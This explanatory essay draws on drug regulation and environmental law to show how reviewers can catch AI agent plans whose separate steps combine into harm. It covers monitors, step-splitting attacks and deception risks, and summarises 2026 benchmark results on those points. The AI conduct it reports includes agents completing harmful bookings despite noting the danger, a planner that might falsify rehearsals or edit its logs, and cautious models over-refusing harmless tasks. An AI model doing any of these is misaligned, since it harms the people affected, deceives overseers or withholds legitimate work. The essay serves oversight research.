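Assuming the rates in APPROVe, a six-month trial before approval with 1,000 patients on rofecoxib and 1,000 on placebo would have produced 7 or 8 events on the drug and about 4 on placebo, a difference that could easily arise by chance. A trial with several thousand patients and two or three years of treatment would probably have found the risk, but it would also have delayed a drug that spared some people serious stomach bleeding.

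Millions of people took rofecoxib. In a 2005 paper in *The Lancet*, FDA scientist David Graham and his colleagues estimated that the drug had caused between 88,000 and 140,000 extra cases of serious heart disease in the United States. They got a range because they used relative risks from different trials.

A plan can cause this kind of harm too, by making an ordinary problem somewhat more frequent. Suppose medication errors rise from 8 a month to 12 after the migration. The cause might be missing allergy records, unfamiliar screens, or several new doctors who started that week. The hospital may not be able to tell which from its logs alone. Moving half the wards first would allow a comparison, as long as the wards were similar and the hospital kept the old database until it had enough data.

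### Terfenadine: a danger in combination

Terfenadine, sold as Seldane, relieved hay fever without making people sleepy. It became dangerous mainly when patients took something else as well.

- **1985:** The FDA approved it.
- **1990:** Monahan and colleagues described in *JAMA* a 39-year-old woman who developed a life-threatening heart rhythm while taking terfenadine and ketoconazole, an antifungal drug.
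- **1992:** The FDA required a boxed warning about such combinations.
- **1996:** The agency approved fexofenadine, a closely related drug without this danger.
- **1997:** It proposed to withdraw terfenadine's approval.
- **Early 1998:** The manufacturer stopped selling terfenadine in the United States.

The body normally protects itself. An enzyme, found mostly in the liver and gut, converts nearly all the terfenadine into fexofenadine before it reaches the rest of the body. Ketoconazole and some antibiotics block this enzyme. Unconverted terfenadine then builds up in the blood and can disrupt the electrical signals that control the heartbeat. At normal doses in healthy people, this is a joint harm much like the hospital's. Terfenadine depends on a safeguard, and the second drug removes it. (An overdose or a damaged liver could produce the same danger without a second drug.)

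Ordinary trials before approval were unlikely to find this interaction, because few patients in them would have been taking both drugs. A tiny trial could have found it in time if somebody had known which combination to test. Honig and colleagues gave six healthy volunteers terfenadine, then added ketoconazole, and reported in *JAMA* in 1993 that unconverted terfenadine appeared in the blood of all six. Changes in their electrocardiograms were serious enough that only two completed the planned course.

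The case report worked better here than reports about rofecoxib could have, because this heart rhythm is rare and a sudden case in a fairly young woman leads doctors to look for a cause. Yet terfenadine stayed on sale for another seven years. The warning relied on every doctor and pharmacist to keep the drugs apart, and some still supplied them together. The harm finally ended when a safer substitute removed the main reason for keeping terfenadine.

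Once plan reviewers know that a combination of steps is dangerous, they can have software refuse it in every later plan, which is better than a warning label. Drug companies did something similar after terfenadine and other such cases, and now routinely test new drugs for enzyme interactions and effects on heart rhythm. Later patients benefit from that knowledge, but it came from harm to earlier patients.

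### What plans lack

Drug surveillance works as well as it does because many people take the same substance, most resulting injuries fit categories that doctors already know, and some doctors report them. A large vendor might come close to these conditions with a migration plan that it runs at hundreds of hospitals and monitors in the same way each time. A plan that an AI system writes for one organisation and runs once may have no second case to compare with the first, no established name for what went wrong, and nobody whose job includes reporting it.

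People who propose approving AI plans quickly and relying on monitoring are borrowing from a system that is slow even under favourable conditions. The median time to a drug's first safety event was 4.2 years, which is tolerable when a drug will be on sale for decades, but monitoring that slow would be useless for a migration with a recovery window of 7 days.

None of these studies observed an AI plan, so their delays do not predict how long it would take to catch a harmful one. Software can detect some faults in seconds, and an operator can stop its own agents without negotiating with a manufacturer. The studies also did not measure how often plans do harm, and they could not count injuries that nobody connected with a drug. Harm from plans may go unrecognized more often, because doctors learn to ask what a patient has been taking, but few people would think to ask which AI plan had altered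 a medical record.

An operator can estimate some detection delays by planting errors. Before the migration, the hospital could add 20 fictitious patients with allergies to the old database and deliberately leave those allergies out of the new copy. If the integrity checks find 19 of the 20 gaps on the first night, the hospital has a rough estimate of its detection delay for this kind of error. If they find none, the hospital learns of the problem while it still has the old database.

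## Regulatory precedents: changing products, concealed evidence and split projects

Rofecoxib and terfenadine were chemically the same when they left the market as when the FDA approved them. To that extent, Lyons is right that regulators can manage drugs because a drug's chemistry is fixed. But regulators have also dealt with medical software that changes after approval, bacteria that adapt to antibiotics, companies that hide bad results, and developers who build a large project in small pieces. These cases resemble AI plans more closely than ordinary drugs do.

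### Approving a change before anyone makes it

A manufacturer that wants to make a significant change to a medical device normally has to go back to the FDA first. That requirement works less well for AI software that its maker retrains every few months than for a pacemaker. Since December 2022, US law has let the FDA approve certain future changes along with the device, in a predetermined change control plan. A change that follows an approved plan needs no new application. The agency accepted the first such plans as early as 2020, according to a summary by the law firm Covington, *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026).

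FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) asks for three documents, and the FDA's 2025 version of the same guidance keeps all three:

- A description of modifications lists the planned changes. They should be few, specific and testable. The manufacturer also states how often it expects to make them, whether software or people will do so, and whether every device will change or only those at certain sites.
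- A modification protocol explains how the manufacturer will develop and test each change, what result counts as a pass, and how it will inform users. If a change fails its test and the cause lies in the change itself, the manufacturer must record the failure and not release the change.
- An impact assessment covers the benefits and risks of each change alone, the effect of one change on another, and the cumulative effect of them all.

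One of the guidance's invented examples is software that monitors intensive-care patients' vital signs and sounds an alarm when they become unstable. The manufacturer plans to retrain it to give fewer false alarms without missing many more emergencies. If the new version passes the tests agreed in the change plan, the manufacturer can release it without asking the regulator again. If the retrained software also turns out to predict emergencies before they start, the manufacturer must file a new application before claiming this, even though it would be an improvement, because the plan included no way to test predictions.

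The method of testing matters too. In another example, a manufacturer retrains software that recommends ventilator settings, as its change plan allows, but has to judge the results by a different standard from the one it promised. The FDA would require a new application here as well.

The guidance is also meant to prevent a device from getting slowly worse through a series of small changes. Manufacturers should compare each new version with the original as well as with the version before it. Suppose the alarm software detects 95 percent of emergencies. If each version is allowed to be one percentage point worse than the last, the detection rate could fall to 85 percent after ten updates. If each version can be no more than one point worse than the original, the rate can't fall below 94 percent.

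The FDA is willing to consider changes that software makes automatically, and suggests that manufacturers limit the range of those changes. All changes must keep the device within its intended use. A manufacturer that departs from its approved change plan generally may not sell the altered device, and the FDA can have it seized.

### Which revisions the hospital could approve in advance

The FDA designed this scheme for devices, but it could also work for an adaptive AI plan. Suppose the hospital decides to keep backups for 30 days, pause its integrity checks for 10 days, and delete the old database as before. The planner asks in advance for permission to extend the pause to 20 days if copying is slow, and to keep backups for only 14 days if storage runs short. Staff still need 2 days to restore the records.

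| Revisions made | Backups kept for | Checks paused for | Time between the first check and the backup's expiry |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30 days | 10 days | 20 days |
| Longer pause | 30 days | 20 days | 10 days |
| Shorter backups | 14 days | 10 days | 4 days |
| Both | 14 days | 20 days | None: the backup expires 6 days before the first check |

Either revision is acceptable alone, but together they recreate the original problem. A reviewer who asks for the cumulative effect, as the FDA does, would see this before the migration starts. The hospital could then approve both revisions on the condition that backups always outlast the pause by at least 2 days. Software can check this condition before a revision takes effect by reading the setting on the storage server instead of relying on the planner's account.

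Reviewers could approve many other revisions in advance because they can specify the allowed range and test for problems. For example, the planner might change the order in which wards move, copy fewer records at a time, or retry a failed copy. Reviewers should be much more reluctant to approve in advance any revision that gives agents access to another system, sends data to a new recipient, makes a deletion happen earlier, or replaces one of the agreed tests.

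The planner will eventually meet a case that nobody foresaw. For example, it might find that the new system can't open thousands of scanned letters and propose sending them to an outside company for conversion. Even if this is a good idea, it needs a new review, because the original reviewers never considered whether that company should see patients' letters.

While the FDA reviews a change to a device, the manufacturer can keep selling the approved version, but a half-finished plan may have no approved version to return to. If half the hospital's wards are using the new system when the planner asks for a new review, the agents need a safe place to stop, such as keeping both systems running with the old database locked against deletion. Reviewers should approve this stopping arrangement along with the plan. It must also stop backups from expiring, because if only the agents pause, the time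 available for recovery runs down during the review.

### Locked or adaptive

Advance approval of changes has been controversial since the FDA first proposed it in 2019. Babic, Gerke and colleagues (2019), in *Algorithms on Regulatory Lockdown in Medicine*, described what they called the "update problem". A regulator can either authorise only the submitted version of an algorithm, which is then "locked", or authorise an "adaptive" algorithm that keeps learning. Regulators rarely face this choice with drugs and ordinary devices.

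The FDA's change plans are a compromise between locked and adaptive algorithms, but Babic and colleagues thought that this distinction missed the main risks. A locked algorithm can become unreliable because its surroundings have changed. The mix of patients may change, as when a hospital starts treating more children (covariate shift). The relationship between symptoms and disease may also change, as when a new virus causes a familiar cough (concept drift). An algorithm may also be unstable, giving very different answers for two similar patients. Babic and colleagues wanted regulators to concentrate more on continuous monitoring and less on plans for future changes.

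Freezing something does not keep it safe, and the same is true of AI plans. A hospital's AI agents might follow an approved migration plan exactly, but the plan is no longer safe if another department shortens the backups on the second day. Approval should therefore cover the plan's setting as well as the plan itself.

Continuous monitoring suits medical algorithms better than it suits plans. A hospital that notices its software missing more tumours can protect patients scanned later, but the migration happens only once. The shorter the recovery window, the more reviewers have to do in advance, which favours the FDA's change plans over the monitoring that Babic and colleagues preferred.

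*Should the Use of Adaptive Machine Learning Systems in Medicine be Classified as Research* argues that there is a strong initial case for regulating a medical system's continuous learning as research. Research on people normally requires an ethics committee's approval and the participants' consent. These requirements would be excessive for a planner that adjusts its copying speed, but more appropriate for one that tried different dosing reminders on different patients to find out which worked best.

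### Proposals for generative AI in medicine

In August 2026 the FDA published a discussion paper on medical devices that use generative AI. Such devices are harder to fit into a change plan because they accept open-ended requests and can answer similar ones differently. PYMNTS's *FDA Weighs Clinician-Style Tests for Generative AI Medical Devices* (2026) reports that the agency is considering competence tests somewhat like those for doctors. The manufacturer would first test the device's knowledge, analysis, communication and safety on benchmarks, then confirm that it works with real patients and clinicians, which would not always require a new clinical trial.

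According to Covington, the paper bases risk on how much the software does and how serious an error would be. Software that gives information ranks lower on the first scale than software that acts by itself. The FDA also asks whether it could accept more uncertainty before a device goes on sale if the manufacturer monitors it closely afterwards. For an AI plan, the answer should depend on whether monitoring could detect an error within the recovery window, which neither scale measures. Deleting a locked database may involve the same autonomy, and do the same harm if nobody notices, whether staff have 30 days to restore it or cannot restore it at all. Monitoring can help only if they can restore it.

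Many of these devices will depend on a general-purpose model from another company, which may update it at any time. The FDA wants to know what contracts and technical controls could help manufacturers notice such updates and respond to them. Plan reviewers also need to notice and respond to model updates. If a developer replaces the planner's model on the third day of the migration, later revisions will come from a planner the reviewers never assessed, even if it has the same name. The hospital could require a fixed version until the migration ends, or a new review if the version changes.

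The paper also discusses agentic AI, which can plan and carry out multi-step tasks, but proposes no separate rules for it. *Regulating a Moving Target* (Lenz, 2026) lists agentic AI among the subjects of the paper's 26 questions. FDA's *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* says that the paper is neither guidance nor a proposal to change policy. The agency asked for comments by 19 October, so any formal rules are some way off. According to RAPS's *Experts favor a new regulatory framework for clinical AI models*, former FDA commissioner Scott Gottlieb wants Congress to create a separate framework for models that academic medical centres develop and use themselves. A hospital that writes and runs its own AI plans is in a similar position, because it can harm its patients without selling a product.

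The United Kingdom is also reconsidering its rules. In 2023 its medicines and devices regulator, the MHRA, published principles with the FDA and Health Canada under which change plans should be focused and bounded. In 2025 the MHRA set up a national commission on AI in healthcare. The commission sought evidence into early 2026 on how to keep patients safe as AI systems change and how to divide responsibility among companies, health services and clinicians.

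### Antibiotics: a fixed drug and a changing target

Antibiotics show that a product can stop working even if neither it nor its maker changes. When a patient takes an antibiotic, the most susceptible bacteria die and the resistant ones survive and multiply. Over many patients, this makes the bacteria harder to treat.

In 1993 the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) recommended ciprofloxacin and similar drugs for gonorrhoea. By the first half of 2006, about 13 percent of the samples it tested were resistant, and in 2007 it withdrew the recommendation. The original trials had been right, but the bacteria had changed since then. Health agencies handle such changes by testing samples regularly and deciding in advance what level of resistance is too high. For gonorrhoea, the World Health Organization's threshold is 5 percent.

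A plan can become less effective in the same way if people respond to it. Suppose a bank's agents freeze any account that receives five transfers from strangers within an hour. Fraudsters will learn to stop at four, so such a plan needs regular testing and an expiry date even if nobody changes it. The hospital's migration is less exposed because missing allergy records do not adapt to the integrity checks.

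Reviewing plans may have a similar effect on planners. Suppose a planner writes 1,000 plans, of which 100 are dangerous, and critics can recognise 90 of those. The critics pass the other 910 plans, including 10 dangerous ones. If the developer then trains the planner to imitate the plans that passed, it will learn to avoid the faults that critics recognise, but it may also learn to reproduce the faults they miss. The critics will then find fewer faults, and the planner will seem safer than it is.

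Doctors slow resistance by keeping some antibiotics in reserve. Reviewers can likewise keep some critics and tests out of the planner's training and use them only for occasional audits. The FDA similarly tells manufacturers to keep test data away from the software's developers, and asks how they will stop developers from learning too much about a reused test set.

### Invented patients in a drug trial

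The people who test a drug can lie about its side effects, although the drug itself cannot. Telithromycin, sold as Ketek, was an antibiotic for respiratory infections, including some resistant to older drugs. The FDA was worried about liver damage and asked the manufacturer, Aventis, for a large safety study. Aventis recruited about 24,000 patients through more than 1,800 doctors.

One of those doctors, Anne Kirkman Campbell of Gadsden, Alabama, enrolled more than 400 people and was paid $400 for each. Ann Marie Cisneros, who had monitored the study for a contractor, later told Congress that this was about 1 percent of the town's adults. Another practice in Gadsden had enrolled 12. None of Campbell's patients had withdrawn or lost touch with the study. If 5 percent normally drop out, the chance that none of 400 would do so is about 1 in 800 million. FDA inspectors found that Campbell had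 falsified data, and she went to prison for fraud.

The inspection worked, but the FDA handled the result badly. David Ross, a doctor who had reviewed the drug for the agency, described what followed in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in 2007. In January 2003 FDA managers presented the study to an outside advisory committee without mentioning the doubts about its integrity, and the committee voted 11 to 1 for approval. The agency then set the study aside and approved telithromycin in April 2004, relying partly on reports of side effects from countries where it was already on sale, although such reports miss most reactions. In 2006 doctors in North Carolina described three patients who had severe liver injury after taking the drug, one of whom died. The FDA removed two of the drug's three approved uses in 2007.

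The FDA had stopped relying on the fraudulent study, so the fraud did not by itself produce the approval. But the agency approved the drug without ever getting sound results from the large study it had asked for. If the hospital's reviewers learn that a rehearsal was unreliable, they should tell everyone who is advising them and treat the question it was meant to answer as still open.

### Antidepressant trials that went missing

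Companies can mislead doctors without inventing data. In a 2008 study in the *New England Journal of Medicine*, Turner and colleagues compared what the FDA knew about 12 antidepressants with what doctors could read in journals. They started from the 74 trials, with 12,564 patients, that companies had registered with the agency.

| FDA's judgement of the trial | Trials | Published in line with that judgement | Published as if positive | Not published |
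|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 38 | 37 | – | 1 |
| Negative or questionable | 36 | 3 | 11 | 22 |

A doctor who read all 51 published trials would have thought that 94 percent of them were positive. The FDA's reviewers judged 51 percent of all 74 trials positive. The published trials also exaggerated the drugs' effect by 32 percent on average. When Turner and colleagues combined the FDA's data, they still found each drug better than a placebo. They could not tell whether the companies, the researchers or the journals were responsible for each missing trial.

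The FDA avoided this mistake because it had records that doctors lacked. It had a list of trials from before anyone knew the results, and it had the original protocols, so it could see when a published article had replaced the planned outcome with a more flattering one. Reporting has since improved. In 2005 leading medical journals began to require researchers to register a trial before enrolling patients, and a 2007 US law requires sponsors to register most drug trials and publicly report the results of many. In 2022 Turner and colleagues found that journals had published 7 of the 15 negative trials of four newer antidepressants as negative, compared with 3 of 36 for the older ones.

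### Registration, inspection and raw data for planners

The log of a planner's drafts and rehearsals is the counterpart of trial registration. The operator should record the test and pass mark for each rehearsal before it starts, so that the planner cannot change the measure of success afterwards, as happened in some of the antidepressant articles.

Reviewers also need raw data. The FDA receives results for individual patients and can redo a company's analysis, and the hospital's reviewers could ask for the rehearsal's output files as well as the planner's summary. Suppose the planner reports that it copied 99.9 percent of fields correctly. With 200,000 patients and 20 fields each, 4,000 fields are still wrong, and all of them could be allergy fields. The summary would be true, but a reviewer could find the danger only by counting the errors in allergy fields separately.

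Inspection is harder to reproduce. FDA inspectors visit a sample of trial sites and compare the sponsor's data with patients' charts, which the sponsor did not write. A reviewer of a plan would similarly compare the planner's claims with records that the planner cannot alter. If the planner says that last night's backup is sound, the reviewer can restore part of it. But if the planner controls both the rehearsal server and the log, it could change them so that they agree, so the log must be kept on a system where the planner can add entries but not edit them.

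Reviewers could also rerun a few rehearsals chosen at random. If a planner falsifies 5 out of 50, a reviewer who reruns 10 has about a 69 percent chance of including at least one of them. A suspicious pattern can also guide the choice, as Campbell's perfect attendance record might have done. If twenty rehearsals show no slow connections and no failed copies, the simulation may have left out problems that a real hospital would have.

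Even a good inspection can mislead reviewers about a planner, because the planner might recognise a rehearsal and behave better than it would in the real migration. A drug's effect on the liver doesn't depend on whether anyone is checking. Inspectors of drug trials get around this problem partly by reading records of what happened before they arrived. Plan reviewers can similarly compare the first harmless steps of the real run with the rehearsal before the planner takes any irreversible step.

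Some safeguards in drug trials have no close counterpart in the review of AI plans. Campbell went to prison. Nobody can prosecute an AI planner, though its developer or operator may face penalties. Any nurse, monitor or patient in a trial may also notice a problem and complain, whereas a planner and its critics could all be copies of one model, with no outsider present. The hospital can partly make up for this by giving its staff access to the raw results and an independent person to report problems to.

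### Building a long railway in short sections

Drug law rarely addresses split plans, because a sponsor needs approval for the whole product before selling any of it. The FDA comes closest to addressing them when it asks manufacturers to assess the cumulative effect of software changes. Split plans come up much more often in environmental law, because a builder can often divide a road, forest or pipeline project into parts that each seem too small to matter.

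European Union law requires an environmental impact assessment before governments permit certain projects. This is a study of how the project would affect nearby land, water, wildlife and people. Some projects, such as long-distance railways, always need one. For many others, governments may set a size below which no assessment is required, which gives developers an incentive to stay just under it.

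Ireland exempted new forests of less than 70 hectares from environmental assessment. A developer could therefore plant five neighbouring plots of 60 hectares and create a 300-hectare forest without an assessment. In 1999 the European Court of Justice ruled that Ireland had broken EU law by setting thresholds that ignored cumulative effects, and that developers could not avoid the requirement by splitting projects. Spain lost a similar case in 2004 after building a 13-kilometre section of a much longer railway without an assessment. Accepting Spain's argument that the section was too short to count would have let any government avoid assessing a long railway by building it in short sections.

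The EU rule depends on effects, so nobody has to prove that a developer meant to evade it. This matters for AI plans, since the hospital's plan may be split only because storage and databases belong to different departments. If reviewers exempt low-risk plans, they should decide whether the exemption applies by assessing everything a planner is doing to the same records together, not each request separately.

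### Connected actions in American law

The US National Environmental Policy Act of 1970 requires federal agencies to study the environmental effects of major actions, including many private projects they permit. American lawyers call the improper division of a project "segmentation". Regulations from 1978 told agencies to assess "connected actions" together. Actions were connected if one automatically triggered another, one could not go ahead without the other, or they were interdependent parts of a larger action that justified them.

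In *Thomas v. Peterson* (1985), a federal appeals court applied this rule to a logging road in an Idaho forest. The Forest Service had studied the road but not the timber sales it was meant to serve. Loggers needed the road to reach the timber, and the road would not have been built without the sales, so the court required the agency to study them together. Courts often ask whether each part of a project has "independent utility", meaning that it would be worth doing without the others.

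That question would identify some split AI plans. The hospital would pause its integrity checks only for the migration, so the pause and the copying clearly belong together. But if the storage team shortened the backups to save money, that step would pass the test for independent utility and still help to destroy the records. A rule for plans therefore has to cover both whether a step has its own purpose and whether its effect depends on other steps.

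The American rules became much weaker in 2025, when the White House's Council on Environmental Quality withdrew its regulations under the act, including the definition of connected actions. The council announced the withdrawal in February, and it took effect in April. The act and earlier court decisions about segmentation remain in force, but each agency now relies on its own procedures.

In May the Supreme Court decided *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County*, a case about a planned 88-mile railway that would carry crude oil out of the Uinta Basin in Utah. A lower court had faulted the federal railway regulator for not studying closely enough the extra drilling the line would encourage and the refining of the oil elsewhere. The Supreme Court reversed without dissent. It held that the regulator did not have to assess separate projects over which it had no authority, and that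 judges should usually defer to an agency's decision about the scope of its study.

The ruling concerns the effects of other people's projects, so it does not let a company split one railway into ten and have each piece assessed as if the others did not exist. There is a good practical argument for the ruling. Without a limit on which effects count, an agency might have to study much of the oil industry before permitting one railway line, and opponents could delay almost any project by pointing to another distant effect. Reviewers of AI plans would face the same problem if they had to consider everything that could ever interact with a plan.

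At the hospital, however, the Court's approach would leave a gap even if each team reviewed everything within its authority. The database team has no authority over backups and could reasonably leave them out of its review, while the storage team could leave out the integrity checks. To set a practical limit on the review without creating this gap, the hospital can ask what could destroy the records during the recovery window and give one person authority over all of it.

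### Who can see that the parts belong together

Rules against splitting a project work only if someone notices the split. In environmental law, outsiders often notice, because railways appear on maps and governments publish applications. In 2014 an environmental group persuaded a federal appeals court that an energy regulator had wrongly divided its assessment of four upgrades to the same gas pipeline. The upgrades were physically connected, and the company had proposed them within a few years.

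Splitting is harder to detect in banking. US banks must report cash transactions above $10,000. A bank must add together a customer's cash deposits on the same day if it knows about them, so three deposits of $4,000 trigger a report. Splitting deposits to avoid the report is a crime. But a customer who deposits $4,000 at each of three banks may go unnoticed, because no bank sees a total above the limit.

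AI plans are more like the deposits than the railway, because agents can change a backup setting and pause a check in seconds, on different systems, where no neighbour will see either change. An operator therefore needs a shared register of changes. Sorting it by the planner that made each request would reveal two parts of one plan, but would miss the storage team's unrelated decision. The register should also list changes by what they affect, so that anyone reviewing a deletion of patient records can find every recent or pending change to those records, their backups and their checks.

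The register has to cover more than the past month, because older changes can still affect the current plan. If the hospital started keeping backups for 7 days instead of 30 last year, people may have forgotten the change, but it still determines how much time there is for repair. Reviewers therefore need the current state of each safeguard as well as a history of recent changes.

Such a register is harder to keep when the agents belong to different organisations. The hospital might hire one company to store its backups and another to run its databases, and neither wants to show the other its plans. Both could still tell the hospital about any change that affects its records, much as banks report to a government office without showing one another their customers' accounts. The hospital would also need contracts that let it stop either company's agents.

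## Experiments on reviewing harm spread across steps

With a shared register, one reviewer can see the shorter backups, the paused checks and the deletion, but the reviewer still has to notice that they are dangerous together. In 2026 several research groups tested how well AI systems notice such combinations. Most used benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks for comparing many AI models. Some tests measure whether an agent stops by itself when its steps add up to harm. Others measure whether a monitor, a separate AI system that reads what the agent is doing, raises an alarm.

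A detection rate means little without a false-alarm rate, because a monitor that flags everything catches every harm. Similarly, an agent can avoid harm by refusing most of its work.

### Whether agents stop by themselves

*AgentHazard* (Feng, Ding and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 2,653 computing tasks. In each task, a user with a harmful goal, such as leaking data or destroying files, asks for a series of steps that look legitimate one at a time. Most of the models were open, meaning anyone can download them, and they ran inside three software frameworks that gave them tools. Another AI model read each run and judged whether the agent had done the harm. The safest combination of model and framework did the harm in 20 percent of tasks, and the least safe did it in 90 percent.

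How often a model did the harm depended heavily on the framework it ran in. Kimi K2 did the harm in 25 percent of tasks in Claude Code, 71 percent in OpenClaw and 90 percent in IFlow. Approval of a plan should therefore cover the agents' framework as well as their models.

Not all of this harm was spread across steps. In a closer analysis of one model, the judge, which was given the harmful goal, found harm after the first step in 23 to 34 percent of tasks, depending on the framework. After three steps, it found harm in 45 to 68 percent.

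Dangerous plans can also come from honest users. *LPS-BENCH* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models from 2024 and 2025 on 570 tasks with simulated tools, some from honest users and some from hostile ones. An AI judge read each full trajectory and counted the agent as safe only if every step was safe. Two people separately checked a sample, and where they agreed with each other, the judge agreed with them 96 percent of the time. On average, the models were safe in 29 percent of tasks with honest users and 32 percent with hostile ones. The table shows three of the nine kinds of risk, with the model that did best overall in the last column.

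| Source of the danger | Safe runs, average of 13 models | Safe runs, Claude 4.5 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|
| A hostile user splits a harmful goal into harmless-looking parts | 34% | 99% |
| An honest user's subtasks affect one another in ways the agent must work out | 29% | 62% |
| An honest user leaves out something the agent needs to know | 7% | 6% |

The hospital's plan belongs in the second row because the migration is legitimate but its steps interact. Claude 4.5 Sonnet recognised almost every goal that an attacker had deliberately split up, but it mishandled more than a third of the legitimate tasks whose parts depended on one another. Training a model to spot attackers may therefore do much less to prevent harm that steps cause together by accident. Chen and colleagues also tried telling the models to watch for such dangers, or to ask when an instruction was unclear. This helped some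 models and hardly changed others.

### Facts on different screens

*SEAM* (Zhou, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) introduces 600 office tasks in which no single screen reveals the danger. In one, a colleague asks the agent to book a spa session for a client. According to the client's record, she is 22 weeks pregnant and should avoid water above 38°C, but the session's page lists the hot tub at 40°C. Each task also has a harmless version, in which the tub might be at 32°C, and a version in which the user's instruction states the danger in one sentence. Server logs record what the agent booked, so the results do not depend on a judge.

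Six general-purpose models, including versions of DeepSeek, Qwen and Kimi, did the harm in 17.5 to 91.6 percent of runs, depending on the model and whether it could reason at length before acting. When the user's instruction stated the danger, the rate fell to between 1.1 and 22.0 percent. The same models completed at least 91.8 percent of the harmless twins, so they could do the work and were not just refusing it. Most of them evidently know that a very hot tub is bad for a pregnant woman, but they often fail to connect the two pages and act on the connection. Two other models, trained specifically to operate computers, made little or no use of the warning.

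Longer reasoning helped every model that Zhou and colleagues tested both with and without it. One DeepSeek model went from 71 percent to 18 percent, and Qwen3.8-Max from 92 percent to 47 percent.

In a separate set of runs, the fact about the person was in an email that the task gave the agent no reason to open. Another DeepSeek model opened it in 6 percent of runs with longer reasoning and in none without it. The model caused the harm in more than 90 percent of runs either way. The hospital's agents would face the same problem if the storage team had shortened the backups last month and recorded the change somewhere that the migration plan doesn't mention.

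### What caution costs

Proprietary models from Anthropic and OpenAI did far less harm in these tasks, but they also left more harmless work undone.

| Model and setting | Did the harm | Completed the harmless twin |
|---|---|---|
| Six general-purpose models | 17.5–91.6% | 91.8–99.6% |
| Claude Opus 5.5, low effort | 0.0% | 78.4% |
| Claude Opus 5, no extended reasoning | 0.7% | 65.5% |
| Claude Opus 5, high effort | 0.2% | 41.8% |
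| GPT-6.1 Sol, low effort | 3.6% | 83.6% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol, high effort | 0.2% | 24.2% |

The last row shows why the harm column can mislead when read alone. At high effort, GPT-6.1 Sol reached the step limit in 93 percent of the harmful tasks, so it mostly avoided harm by not finishing. At low effort, it came closest to being both safe and useful. A drug regulator could likewise keep dangerous drugs off the market by refusing a large share of the safe ones.

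Claude Opus 5.5 did none of the harm, but it stopped before completing the task in 21 percent of the harmless twins, each of which differs from a dangerous task by a single fact. If an organisation ran 1,000 such plans a day and a person spent 10 minutes on each stop, the stops would take up 35 hours of staff time a day. Ordinary work would probably produce fewer stops, because the twins' similarity to dangerous tasks makes them look much more worrying than most bookings.

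A low rate of harm in these tasks also does not show that the newest models are careful everywhere. In *VERIHARM-BENCH*, Chen, Wei and colleagues (2026) gave recent proprietary models 150 coding tasks with harmless requests. On average, the models completed 95 percent of the tasks, but only 37 percent without a particular harmful side effect, such as emptying a file that nobody had asked them to change. The researchers had picked tasks in which weaker agents did damage, so harm should be less common in ordinary coding. The harm also did not have to be spread across steps.

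### Knowing the danger and going ahead

In the spa example and similar tasks, the six general-purpose models opened the page with the decisive fact in at least 99.3 percent of runs. Zhou and colleagues showed some of the same models the same pages outside the task and asked whether to proceed or stop. With longer reasoning, the models answered "stop" for 90 to 97 percent of the harmful tasks and 9 to 15 percent of their harmless counterparts. Yet when acting as agents, they did the harm in 18 to 51 percent of tasks, and in more than four-fifths of those cases the same model had answered "stop" when asked. Some agents wrote down the danger in their reasoning and then confirmed the booking.

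This is good evidence for having a reviewer separate from the agent, even if the reviewer is only a second copy of the same model. The second copy has no booking to finish and is asked directly about safety, but it would still have the same gaps in knowledge as the first.

The timing of the question matters too. In another test, Zhou and colleagues interrupted a DeepSeek agent just before the click that confirmed the booking and asked whether the action should go ahead. This reduced harm by only 5 percentage points without longer reasoning and 12 points with it. The agent answered "stop" in 29 to 45 percent of harmful tasks when the fact about the person was on the current screen, but in only 2 to 14 percent when it had read the fact in an email several screens earlier. A hold point before the hospital's deletion could fail in the same way. The request should appear beside the current backup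 setting and the date of the next integrity check, so that whoever answers it doesn't have to remember them.

Warnings work better when they are specific. For the same model with longer reasoning, a general instruction to look for anything unsafe on the screen cut the rate of harm from 50 percent to 28 percent. When the user named the danger, the rate was 2 percent. The same warning also stopped agents much less often in the colleague's email than in the user's instruction. If a reviewer at the hospital notices that the backups will expire before the checks resume, the agents' instructions should include that exact warning, because a note in the project file may have little effect.

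### Reading one step or the whole record

Spera proved that reviewing parts separately can fail, but the theorem doesn't measure how much a reviewer gains in practice by reading everything. The gain was extreme in the spa tasks, where a DeepSeek model that saw only the client's record or only the session page did no better than chance, on average, at telling harmful tasks from harmless ones. With all the pages, it could nearly always tell them apart. The researchers designed the tasks to produce this gap, so the result mainly confirms that the design worked.

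Feng and colleagues tested guard models, which are small classifiers that label text as safe or unsafe. The best one flagged 4 percent of the harmful tasks after reading the first requested step and only 27 percent after reading all the steps. These rates cover only harmful tasks, so they do not measure how often the classifiers would flag harmless ones.

*Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi, 2026) provides the closest comparison between step review and whole-trajectory review. It uses 582 transcripts in which a user divides a harmful goal among several requests, along with 583 harmless ones and further variations. The table gives results for monitors that all ran on Gemma 4, with false alarms on no more than 10 percent of harmless transcripts. An alarm counted as well timed if it came after the agent first committed to something harmful and no later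 than the step that achieved the overall goal.

| What the monitor read and judged | Harmful transcripts flagged | First alarm well timed |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's current message alone | 78% | 33% |
| The whole conversation so far, judging what the requests add up to | 96% | 17% |
| The whole conversation so far, judging the agent's latest action | 94% | 43% |
| Relevant passages that the model had first extracted from the conversation | 93% | 50% |

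Reading the history raised detection from 78 percent to about 95 percent. Suppose an organisation runs 100,000 plans, of which 100 are harmful. At the detection rates in the first two rows, the monitor that reads one message catches 78 of the harmful plans, and the monitor that reads everything catches 96. If both use their full allowance of false alarms, each also stops 9,990 harmless plans, so fewer than 1 in 100 alarms is real. Catching 18 more harmful plans could be well worth it, but people would need a way to clear the false alarms with little effort.

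The 78 percent figure probably overstates how well step review works. In many of these transcripts, the agent did something plainly harmful before the final step, and a monitor could recognise that action without any history. None of the hospital's three steps is recognisably harmful on its own.

The poor timing scores matter less for plan review than for live monitoring, because nearly all the badly timed alarms were early. An early alarm interrupts an agent that may not have done anything wrong yet, whereas a reviewer who queries a plan before it starts loses only the time needed to settle the query. A late alarm would be much worse at the hospital, since it could come after the last good backup had expired. The scores are somewhat inflated, because the researchers chose the best alarm threshold using the same transcripts they scored. When they set the threshold on other transcripts, the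 timing scores fell by about 12 percentage points on average.

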